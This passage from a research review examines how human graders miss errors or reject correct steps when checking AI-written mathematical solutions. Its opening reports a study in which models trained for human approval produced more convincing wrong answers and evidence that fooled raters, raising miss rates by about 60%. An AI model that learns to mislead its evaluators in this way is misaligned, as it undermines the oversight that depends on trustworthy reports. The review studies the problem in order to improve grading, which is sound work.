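The paper reports that the "false positive rate" rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading and 18.3 percentage points on programming. A false positive here is a wrong answer that a person approves, which is called a miss when discussing step graders. In relative terms, the miss rate rose by about 60% on both tasks.

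| Task and source of the reward | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Rise in approval | Rise in raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points | 15.6 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points | 7.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points | 14.4 points |

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate, and this makes it possible to work out what happened to false alarms. Approving an additional wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the overall error rate. Rejecting an additional correct answer raises the error rate but lowers the approval rate. If accuracy stayed the same, the change in wrongly rejected answers, as a share of all answers, is therefore

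(rise in error rate − rise in approval) / 2

Raters' false alarm rate, the share of correct answers they rejected, rose by 4.8 points for reading with the first reward model, fell by 1.0 point with the second, and barely changed for programming. Raters also missed many more wrong answers. If they had only become more lenient, they would have rejected noticeably fewer correct answers. Training the model therefore seems to have lowered their sensitivity (how well they tell right answers from wrong ones), whereas length in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues mostly moved the criterion (how readily raters accept an answer).

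The raters were still making an effort. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Training had changed the content of the wrong answers as well as their presentation. On the reading task, the trained model invented or selected evidence that looked more relevant, and it argued more consistently for its choice. The untrained model sometimes defended one option at first and the other by the end. Its errors were therefore easier to catch by looking for contradictions, the method that people in the study by Si and colleagues used most often.

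The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on running tests. Many wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests a rater had written. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

There are several objections to the set-up:

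- **Time.** The passages had about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words per minute, reading one takes about 15 minutes, so raters with three minutes could only search or skim. OpenAI's graders for PRM800K probably had fewer words to read for each judgment.
- **Feedback.** No people rated the programs used in training. The reward was for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote simple tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Still, it's unsurprising that a model trained to pass simple tests fooled people who wrote simple tests.
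- **Scale.** The models were small, with seven billion parameters, and only ten people judged the programs. Nine of them made more mistakes after training, but the average increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers instead of answers people approved of. These models became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. It is therefore unlikely that just any further training would have had the same effect as training for approval.

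PRM800K's second phase may have had a similar bias, because it favored wrong solutions that OpenAI's reward model rated highly. Selecting convincing errors probably has a weaker effect than training a model to produce them, but the reward model had been trained on graders' labels, so it may have missed some of the same errors they did.

### Patterns that are easy to process

Experiments on fluency in mathematics use much simpler tasks than step grading. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008), in *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, asked people to decide quickly whether additions of patterns were correct. Participants accepted more additions, both correct and incorrect, when the patterns were symmetric.

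The results suggest that symmetry made people more willing to accept additions, whether or not they were correct. If it had made the patterns easier to count or estimate, people should have accepted fewer incorrect additions. Reber and colleagues relate the effect to processing fluency, in that people may take a feeling of ease as a sign that something is correct.

Fluency may have a similar effect on graders reading neatly arranged algebra, though probably a smaller one, since they have time to calculate. Misleading spacing in equations can also interfere with the calculation itself, and it lowered sensitivity in Landy and Goldstone's experiments. By contrast, irrelevant neuroscience seemed mainly to make readers more lenient towards circular explanations.

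### Algebra and everyday language

Dense notation usually makes an argument less fluent, but it can also make the argument look more like proper mathematics. *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra* (Healy and Hoyles, 2000) surveyed high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds about which arguments would get the best mark and which they would use themselves. The pupils often chose algebraic arguments for the best mark, but for themselves they preferred arguments that they could evaluate and found convincing, which were not algebraic. The pupils who were best at writing proofs also used everyday language.

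The pupils therefore seem to have believed that teachers would reward algebra, even when the pupils themselves couldn't judge it well. Paid graders may think similarly when a project screens them by their agreement with researchers' labels, because this encourages them to guess what an expert would say. A grader who can't follow a line of symbols may assume that an expert would accept it. OpenAI's rule to reject any step that needs pencil and paper discourages this, at least for graders who admit that they can't check a line in their heads.

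Healy and Hoyles studied preferences, not error detection, so their survey can't show whether algebra affects sensitivity or the criterion. Notation also appeals to some readers more than others. One of Selden and Selden's students accepted the proof of the converse because its short lines of algebra were easy to understand, so the notation may have increased fluency for her.

### The supposed author

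*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) describes interviews with nine mathematicians at one American university. The mathematicians read three short arguments and were told that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. They then saw the same arguments again, this time as a student's work.

Most readers accepted the arguments when they read them as a colleague's work and judged them more critically when they read them as a student's. One said she had read the colleague's version assuming it would be correct and good. Another noted that readers sometimes credit writers with what they probably meant rather than what they wrote, and thought students in an introductory proof course should be held to a stricter standard.

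The arguments had gaps but no false conclusions. For example, one moved from "n² is even" to "n is even" without giving a reason, but the inference is valid and every mathematician could justify it. The interviews therefore can't provide a miss rate or show whether the author's status affects sensitivity. They do suggest that status changes the criterion, partly for legitimate reasons. A lecturer may leave a gap on purpose for students to think about, but the same gap in a student's proof may mean the student doesn't understand the step.

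A more serious problem is that the colleague's version always came first, so the mathematicians had a second chance to notice gaps when they read the student's version. The interviewer asked about correctness for both versions, but also asked about teaching quality for the colleague's version and for a mark out of ten for the student's. Asking for a mark encourages a reader to look for reasons to deduct points. The interviews would have been better evidence about the effect of authorship if half the participants had seen the student's version first.

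The mathematicians in the studies by Sommerhoff and Ufer and by Weber thought they were reading students' work, so they had reason to expect mistakes. Given this result, they might have missed more errors in proofs by a respected colleague. Step graders usually know that a language model wrote the solution, and how much they trust it probably depends on how good they think the model is. A grader who has read a hundred correct solutions from a new model may begin to trust its work as they would a colleague's.

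### From whole answers to single steps

Labeling each step could weaken some of these effects, because a grader who has to decide whether line 4 follows from line 3 can rely less on a general impression. Wen and colleagues suggest studying whether graders who give more detailed feedback are harder to mislead. But many solutions also use confident wording within individual steps, and phrases like "clearly" and "it is well known that" often appear where a reason is missing.

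A project could remove such words automatically before graders see a solution. This might make graders' criteria more consistent, but the words are sometimes useful warnings that a step lacks support. Rewriting whole solutions in a neutral style would be riskier, because the rewriting program might fix an error or add one.

The language models in these experiments date from about 2022 to 2024. Current models write differently and make fewer obvious mistakes, so the size of the effects may have changed, even if people still respond to length and tone in the same way. A newer paper, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), reports that explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, but its judges were language models, not people.

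Annotation projects could measure these effects on their own graders with the quality-control questions that many already use. They would write a hesitant and a confident version of each step, whether wrong or correct, and show each grader only one of the two. If a confident tone raised the miss rate from 30% to 40%, about 350 judgments of wrong steps in each version would usually be enough to detect the increase.

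## Correct steps marked as errors

A grader who learns to distrust confident wording will probably catch more errors, but may also start to reject correct steps. These false alarms are harmful because a model trained on the labels learns to avoid sound reasoning. Even on easy material, about 18% of the German university students failed to accept the one sound proof they saw.

### Why graders reject sound steps

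Graders can mistake an unfamiliar method for an error. To find 16% of 25, a solver might write "25% of 16 = 4". This is correct, because both equal 16 × 25 ÷ 100, but a grader who expects 0.16 × 25 may think the solver mixed up the numbers. This unfamiliarity affects experts too. Schmitt and colleagues quote an IMProofBench grader who said, "I was not familiar with the correct solution from the models". That grader recognized that the approach worked, but someone who knew less about the field might have rejected it. A reference solution can add to the problem if graders treat it as the only acceptable route. The AI judge of the Euclid proofs made a similar mistake when it reported a missing case that the problem didn't require.

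Graders also disagree about how much a solution may leave out. Suppose a line says, without giving a reason, that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The claim is true, because n³ − n is (n − 1)n(n + 1), and any three consecutive whole numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number. One grader will see this and accept the line, while another will mark it as unsupported. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes such decisions as inherently subjective and favors scoring proofs from 0 to 7, so that each decision matters less. Step graders usually have only two or three labels, so their instructions have to say which omissions are acceptable. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), a collection of 5,062 AI-written proofs with human verdicts, has rules of this kind, written specifically to prevent overly strict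 grading.

Other false alarms come from gaps in the grader's knowledge. A solution might use the fact that there is always a prime between n and 2n if n is greater than 1. This is a theorem called Bertrand's postulate, but a grader who has never heard of it may think the model made it up. Second graders checked some of the IMProofBench solutions, and when Schmitt and colleagues looked into the disagreements, they found that second graders sometimes marked a solution incorrect because they didn't know that a result it cited existed and applied. The researchers don't say how often this happened, but they expect it to be much rarer among the people who wrote the problems, who did the main grading. Paid step graders seldom write the problems they grade, so they are probably more like the second graders.

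Graders have reason to suspect an unfamiliar theorem, since models do invent results. Schmitt and colleagues note that a model's answer often contains just one mistake, presented as following from a "well-known result". A grader who rejects every unfamiliar theorem will catch the invented ones but also reject real ones. Checking the source avoids this but takes time. Another option is to let graders say that they can't judge a step. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus could abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, and fewer than 3% of the proofs have the uncertain mark.

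A step can also continue correctly from an earlier error. If a solution says that 7 × 18 = 116 and then that 116 + 4 = 120, the addition is right but 120 is not the number the solution needed. Some labeling rules count it as a mistake to reject the addition, while others, such as the one for *Hard2Verify*, require graders to reject it. In the second phase of OpenAI's PRM800K, graders avoided this problem by stopping at the first error, so they would have marked 7 × 18 = 116 as wrong and left the addition unlabeled.

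When grading stops at the first step marked wrong, a false alarm leaves all later steps ungraded. Suppose the only error in a solution is in step 8, and the grader catches 70% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, with each mistake independent of the others. The chance that the grader passes all seven correct steps and reaches the error is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The chance of also catching the error is about 49%. In another 30% of cases, the grader marks a correct step as wrong and stops before reaching the error.

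### When errors are rare

When most steps are correct, a grader with a low false alarm rate can still flag more correct steps than wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a grader who catches 70% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones will flag, on average, 35 wrong steps and 47.5 correct ones. Only about 42% of those flags fall on real errors.

In general, if a share p of the steps is wrong, the share of flags that fall on real errors is

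pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

where H is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. The next table keeps H at 70% and F at 5% and changes only p.

| Share of steps that are wrong | Share of flags on real errors | Share of unflagged steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 42% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 82% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 93% | 24% |

The second phase of PRM800K, where about a quarter of the steps were not correct, is close to the third row. If a project used equally good graders on a much stronger model's solutions, most of its negative labels could be wrong. Its positive labels would be more reliable, but only because the solutions would contain fewer errors to miss.

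Automatic labels can also mark correct steps as errors, though for a different reason. When Claude Opus 5 checked a sample of proofs from *LeanPRM* without seeing their labels, it disputed one of the 52 labeled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Some steps were sound in ordinary mathematics and failed only when translated into the formal language Lean. These counts are also uncertain, because the checker was itself a model.

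### Trading misses for false alarms

A project can ask its graders to object more readily or less readily. If this changes only their criterion and leaves their sensitivity alone, they can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. The grader in the example has a d' of about 2.17. With that sensitivity and 50 wrong steps in 1,000, three different criteria would give these results:

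| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed | Correct steps flagged | Share of flags on real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 1% | 28 | 10 | 70% |
| 70% | 5% | 15 | 48 | 42% |
| 85% | 13% | 8 | 122 | 26% |

Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between the rows. The grader in the middle row makes about 62 mistakes, while someone who marked every step correct would make only 50 but catch no errors. The choice should depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The middle row has 13 fewer misses than the top row and 38 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

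A second reader can make the flags more reliable with modest extra work by rechecking only the 80 or so flagged steps. If the second reader had the same detection and false alarm rates as the first and erred independently, about 91% of the flags that both supported would be real errors. But the two together would catch only 49% of the errors, because the second reader would reject some correct flags and would never see the errors that the first had missed.

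Requiring more votes to pass a proof also lets fewer flawed proofs through but rejects more sound ones, as Grayzel (2026) found with AI judges in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 AI-written proofs that human experts had already graded for Luong and colleagues. The experts had passed 341 and failed 659, counting 6 or 7 points out of 7 as a pass. When two of the three votes were enough to pass a proof, the published rates imply that the models passed 107 of the proofs the experts had failed (16%) and failed 30 of those the experts had passed (9%). When a pass needed all three votes, the models wrongly passed 45 (7%) and wrongly failed 76 (22%), again judged by the experts' grades.

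### Rare targets in visual search

Research on visual search suggests that a grader's habits may change with the error rate, though the discussion so far has held them fixed. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for targets such as tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the later paper *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

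The rise in misses could reflect lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. The largest review to date, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), supports the second explanation. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches in which 1% to 30% of the images contained a target and searches in which about half did.

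When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity differed by only about 0.1 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. The review also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

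Some researchers doubt that the criterion is the main cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people who seldom see a target get used to answering too quickly. Participants who were allowed to correct their last answer caught many of their own misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets. Both explanations could apply to a bored grader.

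Checking whether a face matches the photo on an identity card is closer to grading, because the checker has everything in view and only has to judge it. In *You shall not pass*, people missed mismatched faces more often when mismatches were rare, and the results again suggested that people had changed their criterion for calling something a mismatch.

Feedback makes a large difference. In the review, people's criterion rose more when they learned after every image whether they had been right. Without feedback, the effect can disappear or reverse. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier research in which people became more willing to report something as it became rarer, perhaps because they began to doubt their idea of what counted. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large group of online volunteers judged images of skin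 lesions. Those who got feedback became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare, while those who got none shifted slightly the other way, if at all.

### Graders who see mostly right or mostly wrong solutions

If graders behaved like people in the visual search experiments, they would miss more errors when most of the solutions they saw were sound, and mark more correct steps as errors when most were faulty. However, the comparison may not hold, for several reasons.

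Being told after each label whether it was right enlarges the shift, but step graders rarely get that feedback. Without it, a grader who has read a hundred sound solutions might miss the next error, or might start marking small gaps as errors because there is nothing worse to report. The experiments on feedback make both plausible.

It is also unclear whether the share of faulty solutions or the share of faulty steps would affect a grader. In the second phase of PRM800K, most solutions reached a wrong answer but most steps were correct. If graders respond to the share of faulty solutions, they may look for something to reject as soon as they read the first line.

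People also fail at the two tasks in different ways. Someone searching an image for a knife usually knows what one looks like but may not see it. A grader may read an invalid inference several times without recognizing that it is invalid, and being more willing to object would help only if the step had seemed at least slightly doubtful. The increase from 7% to 30% therefore can't be used to estimate the size of any effect on step labels.

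Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven ways of reducing the misses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked. It inserted short periods with many targets and immediate feedback into a long search with few targets and no feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as expected if the remedy lowered their criterion.

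Quality-control questions could have a similar effect on graders if most of them contained errors and the grader saw the right label immediately. Projects that use them this way should include plenty of correct steps, or they won't notice a rise in false alarms. They could also test directly whether the rarity of errors affects grading, by putting the same wrong and correct steps into batches with different error rates and randomly assigning graders to the batches.

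### Checks on human proof grades

Few projects have published checks that could reveal both missed errors and correct work marked wrong in human grading, and these checks concern whole proofs, not steps. The Open Proof Corpus had 13 judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect. Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those.

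Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p of about 5%. The estimate would be too low if judges tended to overlook the same errors, and it mixes misses with false alarms. About 43% of the proofs in the corpus were correct, so the same agreement would mean that each judge missed about 9% of faulty proofs if there were no false alarms, or rejected about 13% of sound proofs if there were no misses. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because a coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most came from an error that one judge had overlooked.

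After several hundred proofs, the project began showing judges a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible gaps but gave no verdict. Judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors, but it could also persuade them to reject sound proofs. To check for influence, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's own before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This makes it less likely that judges were simply following the model, but it doesn't measure how often they missed errors or raised false alarms.

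Luong and colleagues compared human grades with those of an automatic grader on 840 solutions to the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench, their test of Olympiad-style proof writing. The models' average scores from the human and automatic graders were closely correlated (0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones). The researchers suggest that the automatic grader may detect details that human graders overlook, but give no count or example.

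In both disagreements that they describe in detail, the human's grade was the better one. In one solution, the model inferred that B was at least C from the fact that a quantity A was at least B and at least C. The human grader gave the solution no points, while the automatic grader accepted the inference. The other solution used an unexpected method on a geometry problem. Its main lemma was false as written because it left out a condition, but the lemma was easy to prove with the condition added, and the rest of the solution was complete. The human gave it 6 points out of 7 and the automatic grader gave it 0. Failing the whole solution looks like a false alarm, but a step grader would have been right to mark the lemma wrong.

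In Grayzel, a proof passed only if all three AI judges passed it. Their combined verdict differed from the human grade on 121 of the 1,000 proofs. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, regraded 40 of these 121 without seeing any earlier grade.

| Disputed proofs | Total | Regraded | GPT-5.5 agreed with the human | GPT-5.5 agreed with the AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human failed, AI judges passed | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
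| Human passed, AI judges failed | 76 | 15 | 7 | 8 |

The 10 proofs in the first row may be false alarms by human graders, and the 8 in the second row may be misses. Grayzel writes that GPT-5.5 supported the human grade slightly more often in both groups, but the published counts show this only for the first group.

If GPT-5.5 was always right and the regraded proofs were typical, the human graders wrongly failed about 18 of the disputed proofs and wrongly passed about 41. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 10 to 28 for wrongly failed proofs and 20 to 60 for wrongly passed ones), so it isn't clear that wrong passes were more common. The estimate also leaves out any mistakes the human and AI judges shared on the other 879 proofs.

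The bigger problem is that GPT-5.5 is also a model, so it may have the same weaknesses as the AI judges. A difference between its grade and a human's doesn't prove the human wrong. Its reasons often depended on one technical decision, such as whether a proof at this level may cite a classical theorem without proving it, and mathematicians also disagree about such decisions.

Differences in the scoring scale also produced some of the disputes. Human graders could give any whole number of points from 0 to 7, but the AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that humans failed and the AI judges passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. An AI judge that also considered such a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 counted as a pass. In many of these cases, the human and the AI judges may have found the same gap and disagreed only about how many points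 to deduct.
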